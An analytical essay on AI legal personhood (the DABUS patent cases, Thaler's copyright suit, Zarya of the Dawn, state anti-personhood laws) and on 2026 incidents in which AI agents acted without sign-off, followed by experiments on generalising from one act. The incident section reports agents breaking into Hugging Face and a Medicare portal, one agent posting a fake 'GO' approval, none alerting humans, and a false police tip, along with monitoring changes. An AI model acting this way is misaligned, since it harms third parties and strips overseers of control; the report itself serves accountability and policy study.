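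Denying that AI is a person can help the people who use it. American law protects much of the material that litigants prepare for a lawsuit, but they can lose that protection by sharing the material with the wrong people. *Judge* (Mealey's, 2026) reports on a Michigan case in which a plaintiff without a lawyer had used AI to work on the lawsuit. A federal magistrate judge held that the plaintiff did not lose the protection by giving the information to an AI system, because the system was a tool and not a person.

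### DABUS as inventor

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist in Missouri, built a neural network system called DABUS. In 2018, he began applying for patents on two things he said it had invented, a food container with a fractal surface and a lamp that flashes in a pattern meant to attract attention. Ryan Abbott, a law professor, organised the applications as test cases. The applications named DABUS as the inventor, and Thaler claimed the patents as the machine's owner.

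| Country | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 28 July 2021 | The patent office publishes a patent that names DABUS as inventor |
| Australia | 30 July 2021 | A Federal Court judge accepts that an AI system can be an inventor |
| Australia | 13 April 2022 | Five appeal judges unanimously reverse him |
| United States | 5 August 2022 | The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit holds that an inventor must be human |
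| United States | 24 April 2023 | The Supreme Court declines to hear Thaler's appeal |
| Britain | 20 December 2023 | The Supreme Court unanimously rejects Thaler's appeal |

The South African patent, which newspapers called a world first, set no legal precedent because nobody disputed it and no court ruled on it. South Africa's patent office checked only whether the paperwork was in order. It did not examine whether the container was new, and it published no reasons for accepting a machine as inventor.

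The Australian judge, Jonathan Beach, did give reasons. He wrote that "inventor" is an agent noun, a word for whoever or whatever does a job. "Computer" once meant a person who did calculations and now means a machine. He reasoned that the meaning of "inventor" could widen in the same way, and he found nothing in the Patents Act that expressly ruled out an AI inventor.

The appeal judges based their reasoning on ownership. Under the Act, a patent goes to the inventor or to somebody who gets the right from the inventor, so the inventor must be able to hold a right and pass it on, which a machine cannot do. The appeal judges had the better argument, because the Act uses the word "inventor" mainly to settle who owns the patent, though Beach's reading is reasonable if one looks at the word alone. Thaler's favourable judgment stood for about eight and a half months. The ruling that replaced it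 binds any judge of the same court sitting alone, and in November 2022 Australia's High Court refused to hear a further appeal.

American judges had less room for argument because the US Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual", which the Federal Circuit read to mean a human being. The Federal Circuit hears nearly all American patent appeals, so its ruling binds federal trial courts nationwide.

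In Britain, Lord Kitchin wrote that the result might well have been different if Thaler had argued that he was the inventor and had used DABUS as a sophisticated tool. Thaler had chosen not to make that argument. Germany's Federal Court of Justice allowed something similar in June 2024. It would not accept DABUS as the inventor, but it let Thaler name himself and add that he had prompted DABUS to generate the invention.

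Thaler gave up the claim most likely to get him a patent to ask the courts whether a machine can be an inventor. No appeal court in Australia, Britain or the United States had answered that question when he first applied, but by the end of 2023 appeal courts in all three had ruled that it cannot. Anyone who now wants to name a machine as inventor has to overcome rulings that exist because Thaler sued. A company that lets software do most of the inventing and lists its chief engineer as the inventor has not had to face the question, because the courts expressly declined to decide such cases.

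Thaler's litigation mostly revealed what the statutes already meant. The American patent statute used the word "individual", and a patent lawyer could have told him in 2018 that he would probably lose in the US. The litigation also made the statutes' meaning harder to contest and drew attention to inventions that people make with AI. In February 2024, the US patent office issued guidance that relied on the Federal Circuit's ruling and required a significant human contribution to any invention made with AI. The office replaced that guidance in November 2025 but kept the rule that inventors must be human.

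A reversibility check on the original applications might have flagged that they would disclose the two designs, but it would not have covered the possibility of a ruling against every later applicant. Thaler could have withdrawn an application at any point before a court ruled on it, leaving no judgment to follow.

### A picture with no human author

Thaler also tested American copyright law. In November 2018, he applied to register *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, a picture of railway tracks passing under overgrown arches. He listed the "Creativity Machine", another of his systems, as the author and told the Copyright Office that it had made the picture autonomously. The Office refused because the picture had no human author.

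A federal trial judge in Washington, D.C., upheld the refusal on 18 August 2023, and the city's federal appeals court agreed on 18 March 2025. In the appeals court's opinion, Judge Patricia Millett went through the parts of the Copyright Act that make sense only for humans, since a machine has no lifespan, family or signature in the relevant sense. The usual term of copyright depends on the author's lifespan, an author's surviving spouse and children inherit certain rights, and an owner has to sign a document to transfer the copyright.

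Thaler replied that companies can be authors of what their employees create, even though a company has no family either. Millett answered that the Act treats the employer as the author of a work that a human has made, so the work still starts with a human author. Thaler also argued that he was the author because he had built and used the machine. The court refused to consider this argument because he had told the Copyright Office the opposite.

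The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026. This ended the lawsuit, but the Court did not decide whether Thaler was right. The appeals court's decision is still binding precedent only in Washington, D.C. Courts elsewhere can choose whether to follow it.

Millett said that people can still hold copyright in works they make with the help of AI. She did not have to decide how much AI help would rule out copyright, because Thaler had insisted that no human was involved. The Copyright Office had already faced that question over a comic book.

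### *Zarya of the Dawn*

On 15 September 2022, the Copyright Office registered *Zarya of the Dawn*, a short comic by the artist Kris Kashtanova. Kashtanova wrote the text and made the pictures with Midjourney, which generates images from written prompts. The application named Kashtanova as the author and did not mention that software had generated the pictures. Kashtanova announced the registration on Instagram and described it as an attempt to set a precedent.

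Officials at the Copyright Office learned about Midjourney's role from Kashtanova's social media posts. In October they wrote that they might cancel the registration and asked how Kashtanova had made the work. Kashtanova's lawyer replied with a detailed account of how Kashtanova had written prompts, chosen among the results and revised them.

In its decision of 21 February 2023, the Office cancelled the original certificate and issued a narrower one that covers the text and Kashtanova's selection and arrangement of the words and pictures, but not the pictures themselves. The Office reasoned that a user cannot predict what Midjourney will produce from a prompt, so the prompt is more like a suggestion to a hired artist than control over a tool. Kashtanova had also edited a few images by hand, but the Office found the changes too slight, or the evidence of them too thin, to justify protection.

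General guidance followed 23 days later, on 16 March. It told applicants how to register works that contain AI-generated material, and it cited both *Zarya* and Thaler's picture. Three parts of it correspond closely to what had happened with the comic:

1. Applicants must disclose AI-generated content that is more than trivial. Kashtanova's form had not disclosed any.
2. A person can register the human parts of a mixed work, including a creative arrangement of machine-made images. This is the split that the Office had just made in *Zarya*.
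3. People who have already registered such works should correct the record, or they may lose the registration.

*Zarya* probably affected the timing and wording of the guidance more than its central rule. American copyright law had required a human author long before 2022, and the Office explained that it was already receiving applications for works containing AI material. It would probably have had to write something similar within a year or so. The comic gave the Office a finished example, with a detailed factual record and reasons that a lawyer had already tried to rebut. Thaler's application could not have done this, because he claimed that nobody had contributed anything.

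Kashtanova's comic as a whole kept some protection, and artists now have an official statement that they can protect their arrangements of AI images. But the argument that a person owns a picture because she wrote the prompt is weaker than it was before the registration. The original certificate did not address that argument, while the letter cancelling the certificate gave reasons against it that every later applicant has to deal with.

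Much of this was foreseeable. The Office's manual already required human authorship, and a public announcement that the Office had registered AI art was likely to prompt someone there to review the file again. It was much harder to predict that the Office would publish general rules so soon afterwards.

### Laws against AI personhood

Some American states have passed laws to settle whether AI can be a legal person. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to artificial intelligence, "environmental elements", animals and inanimate objects. North Dakota excluded a similar list from its legal definition of a person in 2023. Utah's 2024 law prohibits government bodies from recognising the personhood of AI, land, bodies of water, plants, weather and objects in space.

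These lists suggest that legislators were thinking mainly about nature. Campaigners in several countries have asked for legal rights for rivers and lakes, and the debate in Utah was largely about the Great Salt Lake. Leibo and colleagues describe the best-known success, the Whanganui River in New Zealand, which became a legal person in 2017 after more than a century of struggle. None of the three statutes mentions inventors, authors or lawsuits by machines. DABUS could have had some influence, because Thaler's cases were already in the news by 2022, but the Moltbook suit came too late to have had any.

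A fourth proposal, Ohio's House Bill 469, deals with AI alone. It would declare AI systems nonsentient and prevent them from marrying, owning property or running a company. Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced it in 2025, months before the Moltbook announcement and before Manfred's company registered in Ohio, so those events could not have prompted the bill, though they may have helped its supporters argue for it.

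These laws would not have changed the result in any of Thaler's cases, because federal law governs patents and copyright in the United States. A state judge could cite them to quickly dismiss a suit like the one reported from Moltbook, but would already have had grounds to do so. The laws may matter more when an AI system causes harm. If an ownerless agent of the kind Leibo and colleagues compare to a ship injured someone in a state that bars personhood for AI, the victim might have nobody to sue.

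California bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from avoiding liability by blaming the system's autonomy, as Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains. The law does not address AI personhood. It keeps a human or a company answerable, which works as long as the victim can find one.

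## Agents that acted without sign-off in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had approved the attack, and the company only discovered its role about a week later. Two smaller incidents became public that autumn. In June, another OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government website that held statistics on health spending, and in July Anthropic's model Claude had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

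Hugging Face had repaired most of the damage before it knew whose agents had caused it. Lawsuits, company rules and government demands followed, and most of them concern what AI companies must do next time.

### The breach of Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test that asks AI models to attack software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI ran it without some of its usual safeguards, to measure the most the models could do, and meant to keep the agents off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the main dates:

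- On 12 May, during training, an agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file.
- On 26 May, an agent reached the internet. An internal team noticed such activity in late May, but the leaders who handled the next incident did not know how far it went.
- On 4 July, agents overloaded an internal service and it went down. OpenAI repaired it and restarted the tests within days. By 8 July the agents were online and exchanging messages again.
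- From 10 July, agents worked their way into Hugging Face's systems. They took a limited amount of private data.
- On 16 July, Hugging Face announced the intrusion.
- On 19 July, a security alert led OpenAI to its own agents. It made the connection to Hugging Face the next day and announced it on 21 July.
- On 26 August, OpenAI published a full technical report, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an independent one.

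The agents were looking for solutions to the test. Most already had the answer they needed, but they wrongly believed the test would also check how they had found it. The break-in therefore did not improve their scores.

One agent paused to look for sign-off because it reasoned that its instructions covered a test target and not a real company. Another agent, which had no right to give approval, then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and carried on. Some agents refused to take part. None tried to tell a human, according to the METR report, which Bot Mutiny quotes from a later lawsuit.

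Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and found no tampering with its public models. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model that had led the attack. Some agents had also copied private test data into a public dataset, which was harder to reverse because deleting it there would not delete any copies people had downloaded.

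A reversibility check would have caught much of this, because the agents gave themselves new access and disclosed private data. OpenAI later found that its automatic review system, which it had not used in these tests, would have flagged many of the agents' actions.

Hugging Face's engineers first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked their requests, so they used an open-weight model on their own machines. They now recommend that other companies have such a model ready before an attack. The breach may therefore change plans even at companies it did not harm.

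Whether the breach was the first of its kind depends on how it is described. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called it "possibly the first of its kind". Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) said it appeared to be one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack, and a writer at Fortune (2026) called it the first significant autonomous AI hack. But Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) noted that only a day before its announcement, OpenAI had described a different escape, in which a model left its test environment and posted to the software site GitHub. OpenAI's agents had also attacked RubyGems, a software library, in May, though this became known only after July.

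The Hugging Face breach became the standard example because it was large and the victim announced it. If OpenAI had found and published the earlier cases first, people might have learned about the problem from a much milder incident.

### Two acts that did little damage

On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending in Australia tried to get non-public data from one health agency and failed. It then got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs these events from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

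The portal held aggregate data about health spending, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). The agent read public and non-public files, and OpenAI told Services Australia that it had also created a small test file on the server. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that the agent was not believed to have reached any personal information. Comparing the server before and after would have shown little more than the test file, but Services Australia still had to confirm and fix the flaw that had let the agent in.

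In the Philadelphia case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, which left even less to repair. Anthropic described the wider set of incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). It called their impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

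The three incidents became known in different ways:

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found it | When the target knew | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | From 10 July | 19–20 July | By 16 July, through its own monitoring | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 11 September, a day after OpenAI's email | 24 September |
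| Philadelphia police | July | About two months later | After Anthropic found it | October |

### Complaints about late disclosure

Albanese announced the Medicare breach himself. He told reporters that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal it, as Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, reported. He also described the breach in a speech to the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*. In October, the Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in their case "unacceptable", Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...*

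OpenAI's email reached Services Australia 83 days after the agent entered the portal and 29 days after OpenAI's security team recorded the incident. The company found the incident by searching "billions" of past agent runs. That search accounts for some of the 83-day delay, but not for the 29 days after the team recorded the incident.

The government was slow too. OpenAI's email sat unread for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived. Services Australia has also been slow to report its own data breaches. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes an audit of 165 breaches that the agency reported to the privacy regulator between 2018 and 2025. It reported 71% of them at least 50 days after learning of them. Those breaches fell under a legal notification scheme, and OpenAI's agent does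 not seem to have touched personal data, so the comparison is imperfect. But the delays make it hard to argue that Australia already had a settled habit of reporting such incidents within a month.

Officials expected the company whose software broke in to search its own logs, recognise what the software had done and tell the victim. This expectation is also new because breach notification rules usually apply to the organisation that lost the data.

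OpenAI emailed its report of a "security vulnerability" to an inbox for tips from the public, much as an outside researcher who had found a flaw would. The email did say that an OpenAI model had used the flaw, and it offered a briefing. Read as a researcher's report, the email was a favour to Services Australia, sent in the normal way. Albanese treated it as a late confession. The next developer in this position will probably telephone someone senior, having seen how the email was received.

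### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI called the Hugging Face breach a "warning shot" and changed several internal rules. It now requires software to monitor the reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or evaluation. A severe alert pages a human, who is expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI is also clarifying who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

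OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models, and in late August its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold. These changes are the easiest effects to trace, because OpenAI said it made them "in response to this incident". But in the same sentence it also cited a separate reason, the capabilities of its upcoming Astra model. OpenAI was already monitoring many of its training runs before July, so it might have extended the monitoring to evaluations without the incident, though probably later and with less urgency.

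The rule about restarting runs addresses the most obvious missed chance. In early July, OpenAI knew that its agents had brought down an internal service, and one of its teams had seen them reach the internet weeks before. Someone then decided to resume the tests. A reviewer who knew both facts could have predicted that the agents would try again, and could have asked what would happen if they got further. The reviewer would have been less likely to predict that they would reach Hugging Face, because the agents found their own way there while searching for answers.

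### A California rule written before the breach

By August, newspapers were explaining the legal questions. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*, for instance, discussed who might be liable when AI systems act without direct human oversight. California had already answered part of that question with AB 316, which bars defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy. The governor signed the bill in 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the Civil Code.

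A defendant sued over harm to the plaintiff cannot argue that its AI "autonomously caused the harm". A Canadian tribunal attributed a similar argument to Air Canada. The legislature adopted the rule after warnings that AI might operate outside human control, according to a complaint quoted in Constantin's (2026) *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*.

The rule removes only one defense, and the plaintiff still has to prove everything else. Suppose the furniture company's purchasing agent got into a supplier's private price list in California. The company could not defend itself by saying that the agent had acted on its own. It could still argue that the supplier had suffered no loss, or that the law in question punishes only people who knew what they were doing.

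### The LASST complaint

The breach gave lawyers a chance to use the new section. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September. ABC News' *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported its allegation that roughly 700 agents took part in the breach. As Bot Mutiny and Constantin describe the complaint, the argument has four steps:

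1. California's computer crime law forbids anyone to access a computer system knowingly and without permission, or to cause such access. OpenAI's agents did this to Hugging Face.
2. OpenAI developed and deployed the agents, so it is responsible for them. Section 1714.46 prevents it from answering that they acted on their own.
3. Breaking the computer crime law also violates the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful and unfair business practices.
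4. LASST can bring the case because its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, civil society and the public about the breach.

The word "knowingly" in the first step may cause the most trouble. The suit alleges that the agents knew they had no permission, and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Section 1714.46 helps very little here because it rules out blaming the AI, but the words LASST relies on don't treat a company as knowing whatever its AI knew.

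The judges in the Singapore cryptocurrency case faced a similar problem and considered what the programmer knew. That approach would not help LASST much if the agents' programmer expected them to stay inside a test environment. A court could instead treat the agents' recorded reasoning as the company's knowledge. LASST would then have strong evidence, because several agents wrote that their actions were unauthorised. But such a ruling would apply to far more than hacking, and a trial judge may prefer to avoid it.

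Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* summarises the allegation that OpenAI knew hundreds of its agents were out of control. OpenAI has admitted that one of its teams saw warning signs in late May, though it says the people in charge in July did not understand them. A judge could decide the case on what OpenAI's employees knew, without settling what "knowledge" means in law for an AI system.

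The fourth step can also be challenged. Section 1714.46 refers to harm "to the plaintiff", but the agents hacked Hugging Face, which is not a party to the case. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED that his group sued because the obvious plaintiff was doing nothing. If the judge decides that LASST's staff hours are the wrong kind of injury, the case could end without a ruling on the section.

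LASST is seeking an injunction rather than damages. This court order would forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation, either directly or through its agents. Hacking is already illegal, so the order would forbid little that is now allowed, but it would let LASST take a repeat straight back to court as a breach of the order. Whitmer told Lotz he hopes an injunction would push the whole industry to change how it develops AI.

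OpenAI replied that the breach was a serious incident, that it had taken a series of actions in response, and that the lawsuit was "completely without merit". CNBC had reported that the case appeared to be the first public one of its kind. But when Bot Mutiny described the case on 3 October, there was only a complaint and OpenAI's reply, so the case had no force as legal precedent.

Much of the complaint draws on the reports that OpenAI and METR published in August. Other developers could be discouraged from publishing as much now that a company's own report has been used as evidence against that company, and they will want lawyers to review what they do publish. Public anger about late disclosure puts pressure on them to disclose more, and it is too early to say which pressure is stronger.

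Others called for different rules. The forum post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* cites the breach to argue that companies should pay for what their AI does even if nobody was at fault. Such a rule would avoid disputes over who knew what. Ritti (2026), in *OpenAI agent breach strains IP rules built around human conduct*, asks whether developers are also liable under intellectual property law when their agents copy private code. The rulings in Thaler's cases don't answer that question.

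### Five companies and one alleged pattern

In November, four nonprofits brought a larger case in the same court, under the same Unfair Competition Law. They sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, and their lawyers included Whitmer and the firm that had helped LASST with its first suit. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* opens with the July breach. It then says that companies were investigating dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of other events in which AI models acted without human intervention, and gives four examples:

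- an attempt to hack a digital library at the University of New Mexico
- the entry into the Australian health database
- the false report to the Philadelphia police
- the bypassing of a paywall to reach vote counts from the state of Georgia

The complaint groups these acts together as autonomous cyberattacks and "similar 'loss of control' events", though they have little else in common. One failed, one got around a payment page, and one ended up as spam. Grouped this way, each one supports the others. The complaint also cites warnings from the companies' leaders about catastrophic risks, and concludes that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent further harm.

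A reasonable argument for grouping the four examples is that a single failure might come from a badly designed test, but repeated failures at two companies suggest that developers do not know how to keep their agents within bounds. The grouping works less well against the other three defendants, Google, Meta and SpaceX, because the examples all involve OpenAI or Anthropic. For those three, the opening pages rely on what their leaders or researchers have said about the dangers of advanced AI.

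An action can have lasting consequences even when there is no damage to undo. The police lost very little when they received the false tip, and nobody needed to restore anything. Yet the tip is now part of a request for court orders against five companies, where its lack of effect hardly matters. The CBS News headline *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* stated the general allegation without mentioning any of the individual incidents.

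### Which demands were already on the way

Most of the law that people are now applying to the breach existed before it. Section 1714.46 was already in force, and the other California statutes in the LASST complaint did not depend on anything OpenAI's agents had done. The breach gave LASST a case in which to use these laws.

Information Age reports that the Medicare breach led to an Australian government taskforce and a rapid review by government agencies. It is more cautious about an AI safety law, saying the breach gave the government "more fuel" to introduce one in 2027. Wider interest in regulating AI predated the Medicare breach. Albanese had announced a new Office of AI in July, days before OpenAI revealed its part in the Hugging Face breach, according to an expert reaction published by Scimex.

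The American case is harder to judge. On 29 September, the same day LASST sued, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) explains that the administration uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies, Nvidia and the five in the November lawsuit, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

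The Accord came ten weeks after OpenAI's announcement and five days after Albanese's, so the incidents may well have influenced it. The LASST suit almost certainly did not, since its lawyers filed it on the day of the signing. But Lotz mentions other pressures that week: reports of tens of thousands of possible incidents, growing calls for federal intervention, and a request by Florida's attorney general that a court temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology further. Safety teams and auditors would also be a sensible response to almost any worry about AI. An official text that cited the Hugging Face breach as a reason for the Accord would be much better evidence than the dates.

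By late July, before the Accord, OpenAI was working with the security company CrowdStrike to investigate what had happened, and with METR and Redwood Research to investigate how the models had behaved. Outside inquiries after serious incidents could become a convention if other developers now expect to need them. The audits called for in the Accord are broader, since they can also cover companies that haven't had an incident.

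### More control or less surprise

Officials and campaigners have asked for more as the number of incidents has grown. In September, LASST sought an order against one company over one breach that was likely to happen again. Six weeks later, the nonprofits sued five companies and wrote that the defendants "must be stopped". The Philadelphia police publicly objected to the handling of a tip that had gone into spam, which might not have interested anyone outside the department a year earlier. The growing number of incidents may have contributed to this change, but so may the increasing capability of AI models over the same period.

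Some of the same documents make the acts sound ordinary. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called the breach an "unprecedented cyber incident" but said in the same announcement that it expected such incidents to "become more commonplace". Hugging Face wrote that the attack matched a scenario the industry had been forecasting. Such forecasts may be accurate and useful to defenders, but they also give the next company that suffers a breach a reason to treat it as normal.

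In some cases, people's responses suggest that they may be getting used to agents acting without sign-off. At OpenAI, nobody stopped the tests after the warning signs in May. In Canberra, staff found the email about the Medicare breach in a "daily sweep" of an inbox and put it through the usual checks before anyone told the prime minister. Agents may also get used to such behaviour, since experiments have found that they copy cheating from one another.

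Both things can happen at once because different people are involved. A prime minister who hears about the first breach of a government website can demand an explanation from the company's chief executive. An engineer with several thousand possible incidents to review has to sort them by severity and move on. The new rules add to this work, since each incident a company must log, rate and report becomes another entry in a list. An auditor could learn a lot from that list, but a false tip that reached a spam folder would probably be near the bottom.

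## Experiments on what people and AI agents infer from one act

Experiments can help show what people would have done if an AI system had never acted, which is hard to tell from lawsuits and news reports. Researchers show an act to one group, hide it from another, and compare what the groups do next. The experiments described here tested parts of the process by which a first act sets expectations, with parents, survey respondents and AI agents as the observers. None measured the effect of a real first legal act by an AI system, such as signing a contract. In most of them, seeing one act changed what the observers later believed or did. Only a few also tested taking the act back, and this did not reliably undo the change.

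### Late parents in Haifa

In 1998, Gneezy and Rustichini counted late pickups for 20 weeks at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel (*A Fine is a Price*, 2000). The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents came late. The contract gave the closing time but mentioned no penalty. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres began to fine parents 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more. At the start of week 17, the six centres cancelled the fine without giving a reason.

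The table shows the average number of late pickups per centre per week.

| | Weeks 1–4 (no fine) | Weeks 5–16 (fine in force) | Weeks 17–20 (fine cancelled) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled when it started to cost money, and it stayed high when it was free again.

One possible explanation is that parents learned from the fine how strict the manager was. Before it, they thought she might expel a child whose parents were repeatedly late. Suppose that coming late whenever he likes is worth *v* to a parent, that expulsion would be a loss of *L*, and that he thinks there is an even chance the manager would expel his child. In a simplified version of Gneezy and Rustichini's model, frequent lateness is then worth *v* − *L*/2, which is negative if *L* is more than twice *v*. A manager who charges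 a fine *f* reveals that she won't expel the child, so the value becomes *v* − *f*. When she drops the fine, the value rises to *v*, because the parent has no reason to start thinking she is strict again.

The other explanation is about social norms. Parents may have seen the teacher's extra time as a favour that they should not abuse, until the fine turned it into a service they could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini describe this change as lasting: "Once a commodity, always a commodity." They could not tell from their data which explanation was right.

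The free cancellation of the bracket contract could work like the fine. Until that Tuesday, the furniture company did not know what its supplier would do if it tried to cancel. Now it knows the supplier will let it cancel without a fee. If the information explanation is right, a stern letter from the supplier would not undo that lesson, but refusing the next cancellation might.

The Haifa study was small, and it followed parents for only four weeks after the fine ended. In a draft of the same paper, Gneezy and Rustichini (1998) also reported on a seventh centre with the fine, where lateness barely changed. The published version leaves out two centres because their records were incomplete. With the seventh centre included, average lateness would still rise from 7.8 to 14.9.

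A more serious problem is that later survey experiments using a similar scenario did not reproduce the effect. Respondents said that a fine would make them more punctual, and they returned to their earlier answers once the fine in the scenario ended. People may misjudge how they would behave on a busy afternoon. Still, the safest reading of the Haifa study is only that a habit can outlast the rule that produced it.

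### A court ruling and beliefs about other people

The Haifa parents experienced the fine directly, whereas most people learn about a court ruling only from the news. A ruling may still change what they think everyone else believes. In *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage*, Tankard and Paluck (2017) studied whether the US Supreme Court's June 2015 decision in favour of same-sex marriage had this effect.

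ABA Journal's *Supreme Court decision on gay marriage shapes perception of social norms* describes the researchers' first study, which took place before the Court's decision. More than 1,600 people read an article about the upcoming case, and one version said that the Court would probably rule in favour of same-sex marriage. That version led readers to think same-sex marriage had more public support, and their own attitudes became more favourable too.

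The second study followed 1,063 people through five rounds of questions before and after the real ruling. This time, people thought that other Americans had become more supportive, but their own opinions didn't change. Both liberals and conservatives perceived this change in others. Tankard and Paluck found the same pattern in separate data from different people before and after the ruling. Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans’ Views Toward Abortion Change?* reports that the jump in perceived support was twice the growth in personal support over the previous 15 years.

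The second study has the advantage of a real ruling, but everyone in the country heard the news at about the same time, so there was no comparison group. Some of the shift may have come from the celebrations and press coverage that followed.

Other research suggests that personal attitudes can also change, depending on who makes the decision. Anti-gay bias fell more sharply in states that legalised same-sex marriage themselves, according to McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S*. But in the 15 states that had not done so before the Supreme Court ruled, bias had been falling and then rose, Inverse reported. Perceived norms can also move against a ruling. After the Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, people thought public support for abortion was higher than before, perhaps because the news covered so much opposition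 to the decision.

If a court held that an AI agent's contract binds the company that uses it, managers might conclude that other companies accept such contracts, even if they still thought it unwise to let an agent sign. That belief, a descriptive norm, could be enough to change what they do. But if most of the coverage featured angry business owners, managers might conclude that other companies don't accept such contracts. The 2015 ruling cannot show whether such a belief would survive a reversal on appeal, because the ruling stood throughout the study.

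### From one AI system to all of them

A supplier that has a bad experience with one company's AI purchasing agent may become wary of agents it has never dealt with. In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) tested this kind of generalisation in 13 studies with 3,724 participants. They preregistered every study, recording their plans before collecting the data.

In one study, 205 people read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care the state had cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had recalculated her hours, and half read that a person had. They then rated how likely an algorithm, or a person, doing the same job in Kentucky was to make mistakes. The average rating was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person, on a scale from 1 to 7. The gap was about as large in a nationally representative sample and among people who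 worked or had trained in technology.

Longoni and colleagues think this happens because people see algorithms as much more alike than humans. Scores on a 16-question test about AI made no difference, so ignorance does not seem to be the cause. Two small changes to the story removed the gap:

- Some participants read that states use different contractors, whose algorithms have little in common. The average rating for the second algorithm was 4.64, compared with 5.28 without this information and 4.45 for a person.
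- Others read that the second algorithm would only assist a person, who would make the final decision. The average was 4.30, compared with 5.39 for an algorithm deciding alone.

The belief also affected what people said they would do. Participants who were pregnant or had young children said they would be less likely to apply for family benefits after reading about an algorithm's errors than after reading about a person's.

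One weakness of these comparisons is that every participant read about a failure, so some of the gap could come from what participants already thought about algorithms rather than from the story. The result about different contractors is evidence against this, because a general distrust of algorithms should have persisted despite the extra information.

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) did include a comparison without wrongdoing. Participants read about an office assistant, either human or AI. In one version, the assistant deliberately installed malicious software as an excuse for falling behind, which disrupted everyone else's work. In the other, it installed ordinary software and nothing went wrong. Participants rated how likely the whole group was to behave immorally, again from 1 to 7.

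| Group rated | After the neutral act | After the wrongdoing |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1 (720 people): chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 |
| Study 1: human personal assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 |
| Study 2 (684 people): AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| Study 2: humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 |

In the first study, one assistant's wrongdoing hurt the reputation of its whole group, whether it was a human or a chatbot, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant. The double standard appeared only in the second study, where an AI's wrongdoing affected the rating of all AIs but a human's hardly changed the rating of all humans. Even in that study, participants rated AIs as less likely to misbehave than humans.

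In their second study, Manoli and colleagues named the assistant Ezal, had participants rate both humans and AIs, and used much broader groups. They suspect that people see AIs as more similar to one another than humans are, but they did not test this directly. They excluded about 18% of recruits in each study, many because they could not correctly say whether the assistant was human or AI.

A person can react this way without being biased, simply by judging a group by the cases he knows. If he knows four AI assistants and one has misbehaved, he estimates a misbehavior rate of 25%, and another bad case raises it to two in five, or 40%. If he knows 400 people and 100 have misbehaved, he starts from the same estimate, but another bad case leaves it at about 25% (101 in 401). A first case has the largest effect because there are no earlier cases to average it with.

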